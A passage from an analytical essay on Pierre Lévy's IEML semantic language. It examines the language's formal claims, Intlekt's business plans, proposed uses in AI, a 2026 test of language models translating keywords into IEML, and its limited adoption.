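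There are two main ways to try IEML. One is the Python package, which was still on PyPI in June 2026. Its last release dates from July 2018, before the nine roles, and it downloads the dictionary when it starts, so it works only if that file is still at the address the program uses. The other is the editor. Intlekt's *Prepositions* still linked to it in August 2026 and explained how to browse the dictionary without an account, but the editor itself may no longer work. Browsing also doesn't provide the code, so an outsider can't readily run the current sentence grammar on their own machine.

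### Close spellings and close meanings

IEMLdev claims that a small change in an expression produces a small change in meaning, so a program can compute semantic relations from edit distance. Edit distance is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. The evidence is the pair "to go up" (E:.-U:.s.-l.-') and "to go down" (E:.-U:.d.-l.-'), whose edit distance is 1, almost the smallest possible.

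The two expressions are closely related, since both concern vertical movement, but they are also opposites. Someone searching for patients whose temperature is going up doesn't want those whose temperature is going down. A small distance between the expressions shows that they belong to the same paradigm, but not whether they agree.

The measure is crude even for relatedness. "Chief" (k.a.-) is at a distance of 1 from "judge" (n.a.-), "healer" (f.a.-) and "gift" (k.i.-). All nine basic social roles are 1 apart from each other, so the measure can't rank them. If the program spells the same words out in primitives, "judge" stays at 1 from "chief" but "healer" moves to 2, because the letters for life and society differ in two primitives. Abbreviating primitives as letters is only a convenience for human readers, so it shouldn't affect how similar a healer is to a chief.

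The library's documented similarity function uses a matrix that records which dictionary words are related, rather than edit distance, and compares only the words in two expressions. This is probably better than edit distance for comparing words, but it ignores grammar. Intlekt illustrates grammatical roles with a gazelle that smells the presence of a lion, and a lion that smells the presence of a gazelle. The two sentences contain the same words, so a measure based only on words would presumably treat them as identical. In 2019 Lévy listed the calculation of distances and similarities, and how much computing it requires, among the mathematical research still to do.

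### Synonyms

The package description *IEML* states that every meaning has only one IEML representation and every representation only one meaning. The argument is that IEML puts the parts of an expression into a standard order, so two people who combine the same parts in the same structure will write the same string. This is useful, and many data formats lack it, but it removes only differences of spelling, and people may still choose different parts for the same meaning.

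The claim may hold for dictionary words, because Lévy controls the list. It fails for sentences, because writers can express the same fact in different ways. One writer might record that a charity gave blankets to a family, with "give" in the root and the charity as initiator, while another records that the family received them from the charity, with "receive" in the root and the family as initiator. A writer can also choose between the dictionary's word for "sociologist" and a noun phrase meaning "specialist in sociology".

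Lévy could reply that giving and receiving are different concepts, so the two sentences aren't synonyms. The claim would then hold, but it would lose most of its practical value, since the fire service and the charity want to know when their records describe the same thing. A better reply is that IEML's links can connect "give" to "receive" as reciprocal relations. This could work well, but somebody would have to write the functions, just as somebody has to write mappings between ontologies now.

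### Is IEML a regular language?

*The Linguistic Roots of IEML* calls IEML a regular language "in the sense of Chomsky". A language is regular in this sense if a finite automaton can recognise its valid strings. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and no other memory, so it can't match brackets nested to unlimited depth. If it has 100 states and reads 101 opening brackets, it must have been in the same state after two different numbers of brackets. It then treats both cases the same way, so it will accept some string with the wrong number of closing brackets.

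Whether IEML is a regular language depends on how deeply its sentences can nest, which differs between versions. In the parser rules that Intlekt published for the Python library, no bracketed unit can contain another of its own kind, so the depth is fixed and the language is regular. Lévy's July 2020 account allows nesting, but only "up to layer 4". With eight leaves per root, a sentence has at most 4,681 positions, not counting junctions. Nine roles with 3,000 options each already give about 2 × 10³¹ possible sentences, but the language is still regular because the depth is fixed.

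Intlekt, however, lets any of the eight leaf roles contain any sentence, with no stated limit on nesting. If nesting is in fact unlimited, the current grammar would be context-free, the next class above regular in Chomsky's hierarchy. Most programming languages also have nested brackets, so Lévy's description of them as regular is imprecise too.

This matters less than it may seem, because computers have parsed context-free languages quickly and reliably for decades. When Lévy writes that the grammar is "completely regular", he often seems to mean that it has no exceptions, as in a regular verb. IEML's grammar can be regular in this sense at any depth of nesting.

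### Is it a ring?

The keynote also describes IEML as probably a non-commutative ring, with a proof for words and a conjecture for sentences. A ring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that behave somewhat like those of the whole numbers. In a non-commutative ring, the order of multiplication can matter, but addition must still be commutative. The ring must also have a zero, which changes nothing when added, and an inverse for every item, which gives zero when added to that item, as −5 does for 5.

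IEML's addition doesn't appear to have inverses. Lévy describes it as an operation that creates a set, and adding an item to a set that already contains it changes nothing, so S ⊕ S = S. If S had an inverse, adding it to both sides would give S = 0. The same argument works for every other expression, so if they all had inverses, every expression in the language would equal 0. The primitive E can't serve as the zero, despite its name, because adding E to the five other primitives (F) gives a different set (I).

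IEML's multiplication doesn't fit the definition of a ring either. Multiplication in a ring takes two items and returns another of the same kind, while IEML's takes three and moves the result up a layer. Mathematicians study rings with a three-place multiplication, but those also need additive inverses. Redefining IEML's addition so that a repeated item cancels itself out would supply the inverses, but then adding "healer" to a set that already contained "healer" would remove it. Unless the 2015 proof relies on such a definition, the structure it establishes for words is probably weaker than a ring.

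The algebra of sentences is further from being a ring. Intlekt counts junctions such as "but" and "because" as additions, and acknowledges that they aren't commutative, as addition in a ring must be. For example, "the clinic closed because the nurse left" and "the nurse left because the clinic closed" are different claims. The tables still work, since they need only the distributive rule that turns one formula into many cells, and that rule doesn't require inverses.

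## The company, the proposed uses in AI and the record of adoption, 2020 to 2026

In November 2020, a few months after Lévy published the grammar of nine roles, he and Louis van Beurden turned the project into a company, INTLEKT Metadata Inc., which Intlekt's *About* describes as a Montreal start-up. According to *History*, Lévy regained full ownership of IEML after leaving the University of Ottawa in 2014 and transferred it to the company in 2020. District 3, a start-up incubator in Montreal, coached the company in the winter of 2021.

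In an early business plan, Intlekt aimed to make IEML an open-source standard for semantic metadata "around 2025". A non-profit foundation would maintain the standard and host a public knowledge base. The company would keep the editor, build knowledge bases for paying clients, and run a blockchain-based market for private data indexed in IEML. Lévy wrote that the language had cost one million dollars to develop in an academic setting, and he sought about US$250,000 from investors to turn the prototype editor into a professional product. He also called IEML "patented", without giving a patent number or explaining how a patent would fit with an open standard.

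Lévy wrote in the plan that the company had to demonstrate IEML's effectiveness in several real-world use cases before any of this could happen.

It isn't clear whether the company is still in business. *History* covers it under the heading "2020-23" and lists nothing after the 2022 editor, but doesn't report a closure. In August 2026, *About* still described Intlekt in the present tense, as a company that promotes IEML, and didn't mention a foundation.

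### The case for IEML in AI

Lévy made his strongest case for using IEML in AI in his May 2024 keynote to the Knowledge Graph Conference, *Knowledge Representation and Semantic Interoperability with IEML* (Intlekt, 2024). He divides AI into neural models, which learn statistical patterns from data, and symbolic models such as knowledge graphs, which represent concepts and relations explicitly. People can inspect a symbolic model and follow its reasoning, but experts have to define each concept and relation by hand, and start again for each new domain. Neural models can learn from huge amounts of data without that work, but nobody can directly read what they have learned.

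Lévy proposes that neural models translate ordinary language into IEML, "with no extra work or learning for the layman". In the flooded town, a language model would translate the fire service's "temporary accommodation" and the charity's "shelter, type 2" into IEML expressions. IEML's functions would link the two expressions, and a planner who asked about beds could see which link the program had followed. If the translation worked, it would remove most of the effort of using IEML, so the proposal depends heavily on that step.

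He also wants developers to use IEML for the labels in training data. A label identifies what an example shows, such as "duck" for a photograph of a duck. A machine-learning system treats the label as an arbitrary string, no closer to "goose" than to "truck". IEML labels could encode how their meanings are related, so a developer could penalise the system less for confusing a duck with a goose than with a truck.

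In *Semantic Computing with IEML*, Lévy compares this with the move from Roman numerals to place-value numerals, and suggests that one of two identical neural networks could be much more efficient because its data had better labels. An experimenter could test this by training the same network on the same examples with plain labels, IEML labels, and labels from an ordinary taxonomy. The taxonomy is a useful comparison because, like IEML, it records that ducks are closer to geese than to trucks. Lévy reports no such experiment.

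The claim about explainability seems weaker to me than the others in one respect that Lévy doesn't address. A label describes a network's output without explaining how the network produced it.

Lévy's *IEML* essay describes an architecture in which neural networks sort incoming data into IEML categories, a knowledge base reasons over the categories, and other networks turn the results into text or actions. Engineers could inspect the middle stage and catch contradictions there, but the networks at either end would remain opaque. If a network misread a medical scan, for example, expressing its output in IEML would not show why.

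The keynote presents nearly all of these uses as things that IEML "could" or "would" do, and it contains no results.

Some of its premises are also out of date. Lévy said in 2024 that neural models can't organise a world or keep track of objects, and have no understanding of time, causality, space or geometry. Models now write long working programs and prove difficult theorems, including geometric ones. People can still argue about whether that is understanding, but his list is no longer a good guide to what the models can't do.

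Lévy's argument that symbolic AI needs an artificial language rests on the premise that machines can't use context to resolve the ambiguities of natural language. But by 2026 he was taking editorial advice from an AI, which he thanks at the end of *Reading the Present*, an essay on media history, for telling him to shorten it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition*, from the same year, he writes that AI has mastered grammatical structures, paradigms, inflections, prepositions and conjunctions, a list that closely matches the parts of IEML.

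In a post from late 2025, Lévy still argues for symbolic models. He says that machines handle only the forms of words, not concepts, and describes himself as one of the ontologists whose labels and knowledge graphs correct the probabilistic side of AI. But an ontologist can do that work in any explicit notation, so his argument supports knowledge graphs in general more than it supports IEML.

### A test on 360 keywords

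Automatic translation into IEML was first tested in 2026. Schneider, Vitali-Rosati and Lévy write in *Agentivité épistémique et recherche assistée par IA* that no earlier work had examined it, so it was still a conjecture when Lévy proposed it in 2024.

They built an extension for the Firefox browser that works with Isidore, a search engine for French-language research in the humanities and social sciences. When a user opens an article, the extension collects its keywords and shows each one as a grid of nine rows, one for each role in an IEML sentence. For *conteuse* (a female storyteller), the theme is "communication", the "who" row holds a feminine "storyteller", the "what" row holds "story", and the other six rows are empty. Clicking on a cell brings up every other keyword with the same concept in its grid. For example, a user can click on "theory", the theme of "editorialisation", to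 reach "hermeneutics" or "literary corpus". The user builds a query from these pieces, and the extension shows its results beside those of a version expanded by a language model.

People had checked the grids for only 420 keywords. For the rest, a small language model proposes a grid and the user corrects it. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-oss-20B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3n to translate 360 keywords. In the main runs, the program retrieved twenty words from the IEML dictionary for each keyword. Some runs also included sixty worked examples in the prompt.

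The researchers scored the output with BLEU and cosine similarity. BLEU measures how many words and runs of words match a reference translation, from 0 to 1, and no model averaged more than 0.06. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts, and the averages were between 0.48 and 0.56. The worked examples made little difference. Llama's BLEU score was higher without the dictionary words (0.056) than with them (0.022). The researchers also read the translations and found that the models did not follow IEML's structural rules.

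This result weakens the claim that translation would need no extra work, but it is limited evidence of what better models could do. The three models tested have openly available weights, and none was among the strongest of 2026. A developer could run each translation through a parser and make the model try again whenever it broke a rule, so structural errors may be easier to fix than wrongly chosen concepts, which no parser can detect.

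The scores are also hard to interpret. Schneider and colleagues accept that the two measures only partly suit the task, since a good IEML translation may combine concepts that are far apart. A model that files *conteuse* under "art" instead of "communication" loses points for what may be a reasonable choice. Comparing two trained people's translations of the same 360 keywords would help. If they also disagreed often, the low scores would reflect a problem with IEML as well as with the models.

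The paper gives some reason to expect disagreement. It contrasts IEML with Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that aims to give the meaning of each sentence a single standard form. IEML's advantage, according to the paper, is a flexible breakdown of meaning that users can adjust. This suits a tool for exploring a library, but the agencies in the flooded town need a single expression for each concept, and they won't get one if each agency adjusts the grid differently.

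Six doctoral students in digital humanities then tried the extension for ten minutes each and answered questions for fifteen. All six retrieved articles, and five corrected the machine's translations. All of them knew the developers, which the researchers acknowledge as an important bias. The study suggests that people can use the grid after a short demonstration, but without a comparison group it can't show whether they found better articles than they would have with an ordinary search box.

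### Why not let a language model match the categories?

The main objection to using IEML in AI is that a language model can compare categories without it. Someone could give a model the fire service's categories and the charity's, with their definitions, and ask which ones overlap. The model would answer in English, and neither agency would need a third vocabulary.

Lévy's proposal makes this objection harder to answer. To translate "temporary accommodation" and "shelter, type 2" into IEML so that the expressions match, a model has to work out what each agency means by its label. It will produce bad IEML unless it can do this reliably, and a model that can do so can probably also tell that the two labels overlap. The agencies therefore need the translation less as models get better at producing it.

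The best argument for IEML over a language model is that IEML is fixed and open to inspection. A language model may give a different answer after an update or a rewording of the question, and its explanation may not be the real reason for the answer. An IEML function gives the same links every time, and an auditor can read the condition that produced them. This would be very useful in an emergency service or in a court case about one.

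But the agencies can get most of this stability without IEML. They can have a model draft the matches once, ask someone who knows both schemes to check them, and save the result in an OWL file, which won't change when the model does. IEML's grammar and dictionary have changed several times, and a model would still have to write the IEML expressions.

The remaining benefit is the labour saved when many agencies translate into one common language instead of mapping their schemes pair by pair. A model can easily draft the pairwise mappings, but people still have to check them. Any common reference point would save some of this labour. The agencies could instead map their categories to Wikidata, which many people already use, or to the best of their own schemes. IEML would be the better choice if its computed relations saved more checking work than translating into it required. Nobody seems to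 have measured either amount.

### Who uses IEML

Public figures for the Python library show a little interest and hardly any reuse. A package record from June 2024, *IEML*, lists 50 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a bookmark), six forks (copies that other people make to change the code), 109 downloads in the previous month and one repository that depends on the package. By March 2025, four years after the last change to the public code, the library had 55 stars and seven forks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *IEML semantic language*.

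Downloads are a weak measure of use because automated systems also download packages. The figures also exclude people who used only the online editor, so they don't show the total number of users. But the number of dependent repositories, which should show whether other developers were building on IEML, was one.

There is even less evidence of customers. Intlekt's plan mentions interviews with "numerous potential customers" but doesn't name anyone who paid. The best-documented users are the six students, who volunteered for a study that Lévy co-wrote.

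Lévy also co-wrote the other recent application, *IEML-A New Frontier for Semantic Computing and Collective Intelligence in the Cooking Domain*, with Mansi Goel and Frédéric Andrès. The six-page paper appeared in the workshop proceedings of the 2025 IEEE International Conference on Data Engineering in Hong Kong. Cooking is a reasonable place to try IEML because recipes combine ingredients, actions, tools and times, which fit its roles quite well. The paper shows that Lévy has found collaborators outside his company, but it isn't an independent evaluation. A bibliographic record from March 2026 lists no citations of the paper, but this is weak evidence that nobody has cited it, because the record lists no references for the paper either.

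The plan aimed for a standard by 2025. In their 2026 paper, Schneider and colleagues call RDF and OWL well established and IEML less well known.

### Why so few?

In the business plan, Lévy himself rules out several markets because their users have no reason to switch. Companies that optimise websites for search engines take the few categories they need from Wikidata and from schema.org, a vocabulary that Google sponsors. Museums, libraries and archives have to follow professional standards. Online shops use machine learning to handle the variety of their products. Intlekt also noted, before language models became widely available, that automated indexing often lets organisations avoid designing a metadata system at all.

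The 2026 study also documents, on a small scale, the work that annotation requires. With 420 keywords translated, the students often ran into concepts that had no checked translation. The researchers see this as an opportunity for users to contribute. It may be one for a student interested in the method, but a fire service would probably see it as unpaid work.

It's less certain that IEML is hard to learn. Lévy says the learning curve is short and users need to master only the grammar, but he gives no measurements. The grammar's long lists of inflections and prepositions suggest that writing full sentences takes a lot of practice. The students managed with much less practice because their grids contained French words in nine labelled rows.

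The need for other users is probably the largest obstacle to adoption, although this is an inference from how shared languages work and nobody has shown it for IEML. The first agency to translate its categories gains no interoperability, because it has nobody to exchange them with. Lévy seems to have seen the problem. He wrote that interoperability should be the by-product of a "cognitive gain", so that people would adopt IEML because it helped them think about their own field, and data exchange would follow. This is a good strategy if the gain is large enough for a single user to notice, which the company's promised use cases were supposed to show.

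### IEML in Lévy's work since 2024

Lévy has published nine posts on his English blog since the keynote, on subjects including consciousness, humanism and the use of AI in schools. None of them seems to mention IEML. But the cooking paper and the search tool both came after the keynote, which suggests he hasn't moved on from the language.

Lévy's teaching also suggests the opposite. Écritures numériques' *Reflection on Concepts in the Human Sciences* (2026) announces three lectures that he was to give in March and April 2026. The announcement doesn't name IEML, but the second lecture starts from the triad of sign, interpretant and referent, then covers reflective thought, language, memory, society, affect, world, truth, life and space. These nine topics correspond, in the same order, to the nine letters that IEML forms from sign, being and thing. The third lecture covers nine technical functions.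 The fourth is the gift, and "gift" is also in the fourth row of the human-development table.

Lévy planned to argue in the lectures that a good system of concepts suggests new observations and reveals blind spots. A scholar could use the dictionary's tables this way on paper, even if another scholar filled in the cells differently.
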